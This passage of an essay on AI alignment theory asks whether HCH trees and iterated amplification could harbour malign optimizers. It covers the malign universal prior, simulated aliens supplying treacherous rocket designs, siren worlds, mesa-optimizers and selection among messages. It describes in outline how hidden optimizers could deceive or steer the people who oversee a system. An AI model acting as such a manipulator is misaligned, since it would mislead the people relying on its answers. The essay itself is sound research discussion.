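Simulating the user poses another problem because the universal prior is uncomputable. As nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, no being inside a program can run the prior or exactly simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear what it means for the inhabitants to search for universes where somebody uses it. At best they could study users of some approximation.

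### What changes in a tree

A large enough computer could simulate a tree exactly, since the tree runs a finite list of programs for a finite time, but the manipulators have far less computation than that. If the tree runs each of 10^301 programs for a trillion steps, the manipulators inside any one program have at most a trillion steps to work out what the whole tree will do. They would have to predict its behaviour by reasoning about it in outline. That might be enough, since they need to know only the data and roughly when the important question will come.

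Running time is a weak obstacle in an idealized tree, because the halving method doubles the length of a run with each extra level. About 400 levels are enough for 10^120 steps. Memory is a greater obstacle. If a program's whole state has to fit in a message of 10,000 bits, the largest Game of Life it can run has a board of 100 by 100 cells, which is surely too small for a civilization. Nodes can avoid this limit by asking about one cell at a time, but then the tree needs as many levels as the run has steps. Pointers to stored text remove the memory limit, so the worry about inhabited programs is much more serious for strong HCH than for a weak HCH tree of moderate depth.

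People in a tree can also choose which questions to settle this way. Assume that the honest program is always right, and that the tree predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it and learns the true answer each time. Every wrong forecast then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the manipulators start with a million times the weight of the honest program and no other programs matter, they can cause at most 20 wrong forecasts before the honest program has the majority. Twenty wrong forecasts of tomorrow's demand for bread would do little damage, but one wrong forecast about the dam could be a disaster, and the manipulators can wait for a question like that before deviating.

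The tree can also choose the language in which it measures program length. Xu suggests making this choice depend on details of history that take a lot of computing power to simulate. Inhabitants who could not predict the language could not concentrate on users who favour their universe, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they would gain by doing so. Xu notes that the inhabitants of some universes might have enough computing power to simulate the details anyway, or might coordinate with those of other universes.

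Finally, people can inspect the candidates. A program of 980 bits is about 120 characters long, so one person can read all of it, but the text would contain just the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a reading rule. A rule against programs that simulate universes would also exclude the honest program if it works by simulating ours. To tell the two programs apart, somebody would have to examine what happens during the run, which may be far too long for a person to follow.

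The tree could instead stop and warn the user whenever programs that fit the data disagree. A commenter on Xu's post proposed something similar for an AI with conflicting motives, and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, explained why it is difficult. A system that stops at every slight conflict will never do anything, but if it ignores small minorities, it may ignore the truth. In the example of the dam, the honest program has about a millionth of the weight, so a tree that stops when that program disagrees would also have to stop for any other program with as much weight.

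### Penalties for slow programs and the smallest circuit

An obvious remedy is to count running time as well as length. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. The manipulators' advantage of 20 bits then disappears if their program takes more than about a million times as long to run as the honest one. It might well, since a civilization has to evolve, discover its physics and study other universes before it can predict anything. But an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning is slow too, and the tree would have to find a faster one that is not much longer. Xu thinks the speed prior might help, but that a universe with very fast inhabitants could still dominate.

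Christiano asked in 2018 whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could ever contain a malign optimizer. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logic gates, and its size measures how much work it does, so this is the extreme case in which only the amount of computation counts. There is an intuitive reason to think the smallest circuit could not contain one. A malign optimizer has to work out that it should perform the task well for now, and then perform it. Removing the first step, where possible, would make the circuit smaller, and it would do the task equally well. But nobody has proved that the two steps can always be separated.

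Hubinger gave a partial answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). As Xu explains it, a fast program may work by searching for another program and running it, and that second program need not be fast. Suppose the task is to learn a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. The shortest program that fits the examples is 20 bits long and takes a million steps, while the shortest fast program that fits them is 40 bits long and takes a thousand steps. Running every 20-bit program for a million steps takes about 10^12 steps in total, while running every 40-bit program for a thousand steps takes about 10^15. The quicker search finds the slow program, which has spare time in which it could do something malign.

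This answer is partial because it doesn't show that the slow program would be malign. It shows that a malign program could still run under a strict limit on total computation, if the shortest program for the inner task is malign. The result applies directly to an HCH tree that searches for programs, because the tree is the outer search.

### Imitating people instead

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person with helpers, and one might hope that imitation is safer than an open-ended search for good predictors. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend advanced imitation against six arguments that it could cause human extinction, including Christiano's. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would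 be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

In the preprint, Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that forms inside a trained model and imitates well only until the developers start using the model. They give two reasons to doubt that this would happen. First, an agent whose only job is to help with one prediction does not need to believe in a world that continues after that prediction. Second, if the agent's only effect during training is to approve the output of the part of the model that imitates humans, a component that always approves would work equally well, so further training should gradually remove the agent. They are less confident in the second reason because it depends on the model's design.

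These arguments mainly concern malign optimizers in the trained model. If a person would respond to a hard question by ordering a search through all programs, a faithful imitator would order the same search and pass on its result. The comparison with past human conduct is also weaker for a tree, since no human has had 10^301 assistants. Cohen and Hutter's reply to Christiano still applies to the tree, because it concerns which programs have the most weight, whoever runs them.

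In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that can ask the person it imitates what to do, and needs to ask less and less often. They prove an upper limit on how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. A tree could use the same idea by returning to human judgement when its leading programs disagree. In the dam example, however, it would be safe only if it also considered a program with a millionth of the weight.

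A guarantee about imitation may also fail once somebody optimizes the imitator for a goal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue a reward but are penalized for departing from a trusted policy. It finds that the penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted policy is itself a Bayesian prediction of what a person would do. This is more a reason for caution about max-HCH, which looks for the output that a person would rate most highly, than about plain HCH.

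### Forecasters who think they are in a simulation

Kosoy criticised Xu for treating the problem as peculiar to the universal prior. In her view, any powerful reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilization are likely to exist. Without simulating other universes in detail, such a reasoner can conclude that simulators would take a special interest in a mind like its own, and that a simulation explains why it has these observations and not somebody else's. She therefore expected the problem to remain even with a penalty on running time.

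Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In his example, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will approve in ten years of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. Ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case, and it is probably in one. The aliens' values seem more common among civilizations than human values, so it expects the simulators to reward answers that favour the aliens, and it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

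The manipulators in Matolcsi's version gain influence by running many simulations, while those in Christiano's may run only one, in a place that a short program can pick out. Matolcsi regards the arguments as otherwise the same, and admits that probably neither matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

He also doesn't think it is absurd to apply this reasoning to ourselves. He thinks he is probably in a simulation while he writes about simulations, but he acts almost entirely as if he were not, because his choices matter far more if the world is real. He thinks the humans in his story went wrong mainly by asking for a probability when they cared about consequences. A person in an HCH tree who answers the question about the dam can consider consequences too, but a search that scores programs only by how well they reproduce the sensor readings does not.

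It is still unclear whether any of this would survive a precise treatment. LessWrong's index of *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the latest from April 2025. In that post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before because the universal prior leaves out our knowledge that the predictor is itself a computer in our universe. Wyeth still has many reservations. A commenter expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalize it, and leaves open whether it applies to the approximations a real machine would have to use.

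## When the tree searches for plans, advice or simulated experts

A program that predicts a dam's sensor readings has to match ten years of data before anyone relies on it. A plan for strengthening the dam can't be tested this way, because nobody has carried it out yet. When the tree searches for plans, advice or an expert to simulate and consult, people have to judge what it finds by reading it. A simulated expert may have goals of its own and choose its answers to serve them.

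### Asking a simulated civilization for a rocket

*Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (Jessica Taylor, 2017), which mostly restates ideas of Christiano's, gives an example of a simulated expert. An agent wants to design a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens have a reason to supply a rocket that works, because if they have hidden robots on board to pursue their own aims, the robots are useless to them unless the rocket arrives. The agent may therefore be right to expect a better rocket from the aliens than from its own efforts, and still end up with one that partly serves the aliens' aims.

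Taylor found it strange that the agent should design better rockets by thinking about beings who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. The agent is running the simulation, so it does all of the aliens' thinking itself.

To answer this, she built a small formal model. A rocket design is a string of bits with two properties. Its success is how well the rocket gets to Neptune, and its treachery is how far it serves the aliens' values at the expense of the agent's. The agent's utility rises with success and falls with treachery, but success counts for more, so the agent prefers a treacherous rocket that works to a harmless one that fails. The aliens' utility function values a working rocket more if it is treacherous. For example, if the agent gets 2 points for a working rocket and loses 1 for treachery, a harmless rocket that works is worth 2 points, a treacherous one that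 works is worth 1, and a harmless one that fails is worth 0.

The agent observes one string and the aliens observe another. A logical expression specifies each string, so the string's contents are a mathematical fact, though working them out may take an enormous amount of computation. The aliens then write a message, and the agent reads it by simulating them before picking a design.

The aliens can do harm only if they observe something that the agent doesn't. Otherwise, the agent ignores their message and picks the design with the highest utility for itself.

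Taylor's example uses a hash function, a rule that scrambles a string so thoroughly that the only practical way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try inputs one by one. A rocket works if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros, and otherwise it fails completely. The first bit of the design is 1 if the design is treacherous and 0 if it is harmless. The agent's own string gives the agent no information. The aliens' string contains two designs that work, one harmless and one treacherous.

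A random design works with probability 2^−100, so the agent would need about 10^30 attempts to find one that works. At a billion attempts a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Checking a design someone else has found takes a single calculation. The aliens send the treacherous design, and the agent confirms that its hash starts with 100 zeros. The agent can now accept a rocket worth 1 point or choose another design that will almost certainly fail, so it accepts. If it had seen both of the aliens' designs, it would have picked the harmless one and scored 2 points.

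In this example, the agent can read the first bit and knows that the rocket is treacherous, but it has no better option. Taylor assumes that both sides use causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause from the moment of choice onwards. By the time the agent chooses, the message is fixed, and rejecting the design would only leave it without a rocket. An agent that could commit in advance to refusing any design that starts with a 1 might get the harmless one, provided the aliens preferred a harmless success to no rocket at all. This would be much harder with a real blueprint, which has no single bit that reveals treachery.

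### What the experts know that the tree does not

Taylor traces the bad outcome to the assumption that the aliens can observe a string that the agent cannot. She finds this assumption odd for an idealized agent, which should in principle be able to learn any logical fact that the beings it simulates know. In an HCH tree, the harmless design would appear, whole or in pieces, in the messages that people pass on while they run the simulation, and somebody would copy it out as part of the program's state without knowing what it was.

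Her diagnosis also suggests why ordinary imagination is safe. A chess player who works out her opponent's plan runs a crude simulation of a mind with opposing goals, but it doesn't take her over. The imagined opponent knows nothing about the position that she doesn't, so it has no private information to use against her.

The hash example makes the aliens look more useful than they would be to a large tree, because Taylor gives them the two designs. If they had to find the designs by trial and error, whoever ran the simulation would have to compute every attempt. A tree with enough compute for this could do the search directly and consider only designs that start with a 0. With 105 more bits to vary, it could try about 4 × 10^31 harmless designs, of which about 32 should work, and it would need only 105 levels below the top. The tree has a reason to consult simulated experts only if they have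 a quicker method than it does.

A reader of Taylor's post described a case like that. Suppose that solving a problem of size n properly takes about 2^n steps, while an algorithm that nobody fully understands gives nearly the same answer in n² steps, with a small bias of unknown direction. For n = 60, the proper method takes about 10^18 steps and the quick algorithm takes 3,600. An agent with limited time would want to use the quick algorithm. The reader suggested that the agent might reasonably treat the algorithm as an adversary acting on logical information that the agent lacks.

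The reply in the thread was that the agent must have some reason to believe the quick algorithm approximates the slow one, and that this reason probably lets it learn the facts the algorithm relies on. The next commenter accepted this but pointed out that learning those facts might take just as unreasonably long. The discussion ended with a guess that one could probably extract the information, but only less efficiently. The commenter who made this guess compared the problem loosely to P versus NP, the unsolved problem of whether every question whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. None of these comments proves whether the tree can get the experts' knowledge without spending more time than it saves by consulting them, which is the point in dispute.

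Taylor also looked at logical inductors, an actual algorithm with a version of this weakness. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which many small programs, called traders, bet on which statements are true. A trader may work out a fact before the market reflects it. At first, the inductor can use the fact only through that trader's bets, much as the agent has only the aliens' message.

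She thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that takes in every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no part has information the whole lacks. She thought this could fail mainly if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to learn some facts unrelated to those agents, and nobody could use the agents' thoughts directly. She noted that this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The best way to answer certain questions would then involve minds with particular values, whatever the person asking wanted.

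In *Open question* (2018), Christiano gave a similar, intuitive argument that the smallest circuit for a task should have no room for a malign optimizer. He called the circuit case an easy version of Taylor's problem, because the smallest circuit is the best of all possible circuits, including those nobody would know how to find. A tree, however, has to find its method of extraction. Taylor came to doubt that such extraction is always possible. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she explained that she expected even the most efficient agents to use some resources for protection.

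### Searching for the best advice

The tree can also be steered when it has no simulated expert to consult. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano suggests a way for an HCH tree to keep up with anything that some other computation C has worked out. The tree performs two functions. Info(a, Q) is its rating of how informative a text a is about a question Q, and Answer(Q, a) is its answer to Q when it has the text a to work from. The procedure is:

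a* = the text a with the highest value of Info(a, Q)

final answer = Answer(Q, a*)

The search covers all texts about as long as the description of C. If C is a short program that has found something useful, a text of that length can describe the program or state what it found. Christiano told a reader that he was aiming to show that a tree with advice, and a budget larger by some constant factor, would be better informed than a tree without advice.

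Advice works well when people can check it. Suppose Q is "Is 8,051 a prime number?" The tree tries every short text, and one of them is "83 × 97". A node multiplies the two numbers, gets 8,051, and gives the text the highest possible rating. The tree then answers that 8,051 is not prime. As long as the nodes who rate the texts only multiply, persuasive wording can't help a false text.

Now suppose that Q is "What should the owners do about the water seeping under the dam?" An honest text might explain that there are two possible causes and that the existing measurements cannot distinguish between them. Another text might describe a crack, give its depth and the date it opened, and recommend a cheap repair. If there is no crack but the nodes cannot find that out, they will probably rate the second text as more informative. The search found that text by trying every possible string of letters,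 not because anyone wrote it to deceive the nodes.

Christiano did not expect the procedure to have the property he wanted if the people in the tree could read any input, because arbitrarily complex inputs are likely to make a person behave badly. He imagined restricting them to a set of inputs small enough that they would behave reasonably on all of it. In the comments he gave examples of predictable flaws that a proposed design might exploit. The system might overlook certain kinds of consequences, be too optimistic about some activities, or treat two importantly different quantities as equal. People have all of these flaws even when they read nothing exotic, and a few sentences may be enough to exploit them.

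### How a stronger search finds worse answers

Errors in rating texts do not by themselves make a stronger search dangerous. Suppose each text's rating is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the amount by which the top-rated text's rating exceeds the average is real quality and half is error. The top-rated text out of a thousand has a true quality about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the top-rated text out of ten million about 3.7. The readers overrate the text in both cases, but the larger search still gives them better advice.

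The danger comes from rare texts that the judges overrate enormously. Suppose that one text in a million is both convincing and harmful, while one in 10,000 is convincing and good. For random samples of different sizes, the chances of including at least one text of each type are:

| Texts in the sample | Chance of a good one | Chance of a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3% |
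| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

These rates are invented, but they give a numerical example of Arbital's condition that search pressure be too weak to cause trouble. A sample of 1,000 is safe but usually contains nothing useful. A sample of 30,000 will probably contain a good text and no harmful one. If harmful texts were as common as good ones, no sample size would make that outcome likely.

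The tree may not choose a harmful text even if its sample contains one. A sample of ten million texts would include about 1,000 good ones and 10 harmful ones. If the tree picked at random from the texts its judges found convincing, or took the first convincing one it came across, it would choose a harmful text about 1 per cent of the time. But Christiano's procedure takes the text with the highest rating, so the numbers of good and harmful texts matter less than which text is rated highest. If one harmful text is rated above all 1,000 good ones, the tree will choose it.

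When a search selects texts only by their rating, a harmful text may well rank first. Good advice has to be true as well as convincing, so an honest writer cannot make up facts or leave out a doubt to get a higher rating, but the search can select texts with either flaw.

Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2014 about searches through possible futures. He started with a hostile superintelligence that can do harm only by choosing which future worlds to show to human inspectors. It designs what he called a siren world, which seems irresistible to them but hides terrible suffering. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it even without a hostile designer. He also described marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil and are selected because they are the best at passing the inspection. Armstrong considered the objection that good worlds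 should outnumber siren worlds, which need extra machinery for concealment, but replied that the search still selects for seeming good. People in a marketing world might constantly announce their happiness in case somebody was watching, which people in a truly happy world would not do.

One reader objected that narrowing a search does not improve the proportion of good worlds to bad ones. Armstrong replied that what mattered was whether the worlds searched included an acceptable one and no siren or marketing worlds, not the proportion. The table illustrates his point. Good texts are a hundred times as common as harmful ones in every row, but the chance that a harmful one is available to choose rises from one in a thousand to near certainty.

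Christiano's procedure searches every text of a given length rather than a sample, so it will encounter any harmful text of that length. He acknowledged that anyone who selects among a large number of computations may find one that tricks the system. He responded by requiring the system to keep up with the whole process, including the selection, so that the tree would have to understand why the winning text was selected.

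Training a model by imitation does not remove this pressure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, compares several schemes in which one AI system helps to train or check another, and gives subjective estimates of the risk that the main system would exploit its helper. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and for debate, since both reward the main system for whatever its judge approves of. It rates the risk as medium for the imitative form of iterated amplification, because the main system is highly able to exploit its helper but has little incentive to do so. These ratings describe the pressure that training puts on the model, but a model that has learned to imitate HCH would also imitate the search for a*, which rewards whatever the judges approve of.

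### Misleading texts and optimizers

A misleading text and a simulated civilization can both lead the tree to a bad answer, but only the civilization is an optimizer. The text about the crack won because it suited its raters, and what they come to believe from it depends on what they happen to find convincing. If the tree searched for advice on ten questions, the ten winning texts might all be false without serving a common purpose. Taylor's aliens, however, have a particular goal and could work towards it in all ten of their answers.

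Suppose the tree adds a second check after the search, showing the winning text to a new group of people who are fooled by only one in 1,000 of the texts that fooled the first group. They would reject a misleading winner 99.9 per cent of the time. If the tree instead made their approval part of the search, it would be looking for texts that fool both groups. One text in a billion does, so a search through ten billion would include about ten on average. Simulated aliens who knew about the second group could write a message that satisfied both groups, without needing a larger search.

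A text can also become an optimizer if people follow it as a set of instructions. Some of the texts in Christiano's search are long enough to describe C, so they could also describe other programs of the same size. Suppose the winning text is "To find out what to do about the dam, apply the following rule a trillion times." The people in the tree might treat this as a claim and ask where the rule came from and why it should work. But if they apply the rule, they will be running a program they found by searching for something persuasive.

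## Whether an optimizer could arise that nobody looked for

When a tree searches through programs or texts, someone asked for the search and could have decided not to. An optimizer would be harder to guard against if it developed out of ordinary work, with everyone simply answering the question they were given. Natural selection produced brains without anyone looking for them. In an HCH tree, selection would act on messages, and after many rounds the surviving messages might be those best at getting passed on, whether or not they are true.

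Christiano writes in one sentence of *Towards formalizing universality* that a large enough group of people might undergo memetic selection and produce systems to which one could ascribe "beliefs". He gives this as a reason to require that a tree keep up with every kind of computation, not just searches for programs. He doesn't argue that it would happen or explain how. A system with beliefs also need not have goals or search for anything. For example, a village's proverbs about frost may contain accurate information that no villager could justify, because farmers who followed worse advice lost their crops and stopped repeating it.

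### What selection needs

Selection needs variants, a way to copy them, and differences between them that lead people to copy some more often than others. To build anything complicated, it also needs many rounds, and the copying must be accurate enough to preserve the gains from one round to the next.

In a plain tree, questions go down, answers go up, and everything a person has worked out disappears once they have answered. Answers vary because people receive different questions, and only some survive because a person with ten answers will use some and ignore others. But an answer cannot multiply on its way up. It goes to one person, who may include it in their own answer, which again goes to one person. The process is more like a knockout tournament than reproduction. In the tree of 1,111,111 people, a text that travels unchanged from the bottom row to the top has won six rounds, each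 against nine other answers.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) measures selection in bits of optimization power, where each bit cuts the set of possibilities in half. Choosing one answer in ten is worth about 3.3 bits, so six rounds of a tournament like this are worth 20 bits and 100 rounds about 332. A tree of 100 levels has some 10^100 people in it, but the tournament could fix only about 42 characters of random text. The number of rounds is therefore a better guide to what selection could build than the number of people. For comparison, 100 human generations last only about 2,500 years.

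This calculation has a gap, because people don't write random text. An intelligent person writes each variant, and the winner among 10^100 attempts at a paragraph might be extraordinarily persuasive. It would then be dangerous in the same way as a text the tree had found by searching for good advice.

Messages can multiply on the way down the tree. If someone puts the same instruction into all ten of their sub-questions, and everyone below does the same, a million people have it six levels later. Some instructions will spread more than others, but there are only as many rounds of copying as there are levels, and the copies at the bottom disappear when the people there have answered. Suppose people repeat one instruction 5 per cent more often than its alternatives, and it starts with a share of one in a thousand. Its share is about 12 per cent after 100 rounds, and it takes about 283 rounds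 to displace nearly all the others.

### Handovers and shared notes

A tree can have far more rounds than levels if people hand unfinished work from one helper to the next. The halving method does this by giving one child's result to another child, and at a depth of 40 it allows about 1.1 trillion handovers. Suppose the helpers hand over a page of working tips instead of the state of a program. A page of 1,250 characters has room for a dozen short tips. Each helper uses the page, deletes the tip that seems least useful, and adds a reworded version of the one that seems most useful. Although the helpers only mean to keep notes, the tips then vary, are copied, and survive unequally over about a trillion rounds.

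With only a dozen tips, luck would often outweigh a small advantage. Strong HCH removes this limit, because its shared memory can hold any number of notes and anyone can read them.

| What selection needs | Plain tree | Long chain of handovers | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | Only on the way down | Within one message | To any number of readers |
| Unequal survival | Depends on each reader's judgement | Depends on each reader's judgement | Can also depend on records of what worked |
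| Rounds | One per level | About a trillion at depth 40 | As many as the tree has time for |

Inaccurate copying would hold selection back in all three. Suppose a sentence survives each handover intact 99 per cent of the time. A one-sentence tip with a 5 per cent advantage will still spread, since 1.05 × 0.99 is about 1.04. A 20-sentence procedure survives intact only 82 per cent of the time, so with the same advantage it loses about 14 per cent of its copies every round. People who put things in their own words will therefore preserve short tips better than long procedures.

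Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, measured a loss of this kind in a language model. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 per cent per round. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and they instructed it to change the style each time. People who wanted to preserve a procedure could copy it word for word or, in a tree with pointers, all refer to the same stored text.

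### Why a process of selection might produce a search

A message can spread well without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Evolution produced both plants, which mostly follow fixed responses, and animals that work out what to do. A slogan that spreads through a tree because it is catchy is like the bottle cap. For selection to produce an optimizer, messages that set off a search would have to spread better than messages that don't.

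Hubinger and colleagues explain when this should happen in machine learning. Training can improve a network by tuning its responses to each situation directly, or by giving it the ability to search for a good response when the situation arises. Let P be the total optimization power of the training, in bits, and let N be the number of situations that need different behaviour. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) bits, and the training spreads the remainder over all N situations. Each situation then gets:

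(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that each bit of inner search takes 20 bits to build. With 10 situations, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits, while putting everything into inner search gives each one only 50. With 100 situations, direct tuning gives each one 10 bits and inner search still gives 50. The figure of 20 is invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, but the example shows why varied tasks should favour networks that search.

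Hubinger and colleagues give several other conditions. Learning algorithms tend to favor simple solutions, and a method for solving any maze may be shorter to describe than the turns of one long maze. A network that can store and recall information has more time to carry out a search. But training usually proceeds by small improvements, so it will find a search procedure only if the unfinished versions are already useful. The case for these conditions is theoretical. They mention TreeQN, a network that plans by tree search, but its designers built the search in. They also cite experiments in which networks learned optimization algorithms. Still, they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and wrote that the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood.

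A forum post from August 2022, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, disputes the step about simplicity. A short program that searches can take a very long time to run, but training a modern network fixes the amount of computation in advance. The post's example is a network with 50 steps, 100 million operations in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any search has to fit within those limits and uses computation that could have gone into better rules of thumb. The post makes an exception for tasks like randomly generated mazes, which offer no shortcuts. It also accepts that evolution is different, because an animal's genes have to describe its brain in very little space.

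John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that a search need not try candidates one at a time. People solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, and he counts this as search because it works on problems of almost any kind. The post's author would call it "not very search-like", since people may compare only a few dozen possibilities directly. They disagree partly about what "search" means. But Wentworth pointed out that the arguments for mesa-optimizers depend on his broader meaning, and a limited budget less obviously rules out general problem-solving than trying millions of candidates.

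### What a tree lacks

An idealized tree has unlimited computation but messages of limited length, and in both respects it is closer to evolution than to the training of a neural network. A short instruction that sets off a long search would be easy to pass on, and it would not be penalized for the computation the search uses. Because its readers are intelligent, the instruction could be as short as "Find the wording most likely to convince the person above you", which is enough to turn a reader into an optimizer. The objection about limited budgets is therefore weaker for HCH than for the systems it was written about.

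However, a tree has nothing that corresponds to training. When a network makes an error, training adjusts its weights, and millions of adjustments can produce a search procedure. Hugh's way of answering never changes. If he is wrong about the dam, nobody tells him, and the next Hugh to receive the same question with the same information will make the same mistake. Only the messages can change, and a message survives if Hugh thinks well of it, whether or not it is right. The messages are lost when the run ends unless somebody saves them for the next one.

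Iterated amplification does train a model, which gives messages another way to persist. In each round, people consult the current model, and the next model learns from their answers. If people tend to repeat one of the model's phrases, the phrase enters the training data for the next round. This has the same effect as passing the phrase up one level of the tree, so 50 rounds of training allow about 50 rounds of selection.

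An optimizer is also more likely to arise in the trained model than in the tree. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system may have to run something like human judgement, with motives of its own, to predict human behaviour. A model that imitates Hugh would face this task. However, their argument concerns the behaviour of a whole network, and they warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside it. Their conditions were not designed to cover the worry about HCH, which is that a process might arise in one part of a tree and steer the rest.

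### An optimizer built from helpful suggestions

In a tree with shared memory, an optimizer could develop from a series of sensible steps. Suppose the people who inspect the dam keep notes on how to report a crack so that somebody acts on it. One person writes that warnings with a measurement in them get more attention. Another adds that it helps to draft two versions and ask a helper which is clearer. Later, people recommend drafting ten versions, and then sending whichever one alarms the helper most, because alarming warnings have led to repairs. Eventually people record the phrases that worked and reuse them in their next drafts.

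The tree now contains a process that generates candidates, scores them by how alarming they are, and improves with practice. It is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it searches for whatever scores well on an explicit measure. It steers answers towards alarm, which nobody in the tree wanted for its own sake. It also meets the condition that unfinished versions be useful, because each change helped people report real cracks.

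The notes would last only in a tree with shared memory or long handovers. The people who wrote them also had to know which warnings had led to repairs, whereas a node in a plain tree never learns what happened as a result of its answer. Even if both conditions are met, the result is very different from the simulated manipulators discussed above. The process involves no planning beyond the next warning, nothing in it favors concealment, and anyone who reads the notes can see what it does. For it to become more dangerous, people would have to keep adding steps that served its aim and that none of them understood. Nobody has shown why they would do this without somebody first noticing that the warnings had become unreliable.

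### Whether human institutions are a guide

Wentworth has argued that selection would distort HCH even in its plain form. He imagines a node far down the tree that ignores its question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. An argument that gets people to pass it on will move up the tree, whether or not it is correct. An exponentially large tree would produce many such messages, and people would have to choose which ones to forward. The message that reached the top might be highly optimized for being forwarded, even though everyone had good intentions.

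Suppose that each person has ten helpers, that one person in a million on the bottom row writes an urgent message, and that each reader forwards it one time in five. Adding a level to the tree multiplies the number of messages by ten and divides each one's chance of reaching the top by five, so the expected number that arrive doubles. With 20 levels it is about one. If readers forward only one message in twenty, the expected number halves with each added level, and almost none arrive. The expected number grows with depth only if readers forward more than one message in ten. However, the readers may not decide independently, because they are all copies of Hugh, and an argument that persuades one of them may persuade them all.

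Wei Dai, another regular contributor to these debates, asked Wentworth why experience with real institutions should apply to HCH. Everyone in HCH is the same person, whereas people in an institution have different interests, even when most of them are trying to help. HCH also has unlimited free labour, so it doesn't have to economize on staff as institutions do. Dai argued that nearly all economic theories of why organisations work badly assume conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiencies they describe would disappear without that assumption. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too confident.

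Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anybody was trying to take undue credit. He thought the hard part was finding out who contributed what, which remains hard even when everyone shares a goal. He also thought that people reflexively hide evidence against their own answers. Copies of a person would share this reflex, and answers that leave out contrary evidence will tend to spread further. A third participant suggested that 90 or 99 per cent of the tree's work could go into supervision and training, a share no human organisation could sustain. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all that work itself, and that the work seemed about as difficult as the alignment problem.

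Another commenter thought that HCH was especially vulnerable because its members can seldom test their ideas, and asked about a version where each person has a laboratory. Wentworth agreed that experiments would make him much more optimistic. He did not expect selection among ideas to cripple a society of his own copies, because they would be looking out for it, but he wasn't confident. He was more pessimistic about copies of most other people. He said that most people probably believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

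Wentworth has the better case that good intentions are not enough to prevent selection, because his example doesn't depend on conflicting interests. But his evidence comes from organisations whose members remember one another and meet again, so it applies better to a tree with shared memory than to a plain one. His example also produces an optimized message rather than an optimizer. Readers select the urgent message over others, but once the person at the top has read it, nothing in the tree remains to pursue a further aim.

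### What groups of AI agents have done

Some evidence about selection without a designer comes from groups of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models repeatedly played a game that rewards each player for selfishness but goes best for everyone if all cooperate. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 groups began at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 per cent. The same selection rules thus produced different results with different models, which suggests that Hugh's character would matter a great deal in a tree. However, the researchers had set up the inheritance themselves, and selection produced a level of cooperation rather than a new optimizer.

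Hammond and colleagues describe their discussion of emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that belong to a group and to none of its members, as speculative. They ascribe a goal to a group whenever doing so helps to predict what the group will do. By that standard, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound, although no single termite does. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires an actual search inside the system. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, even by the looser standard.

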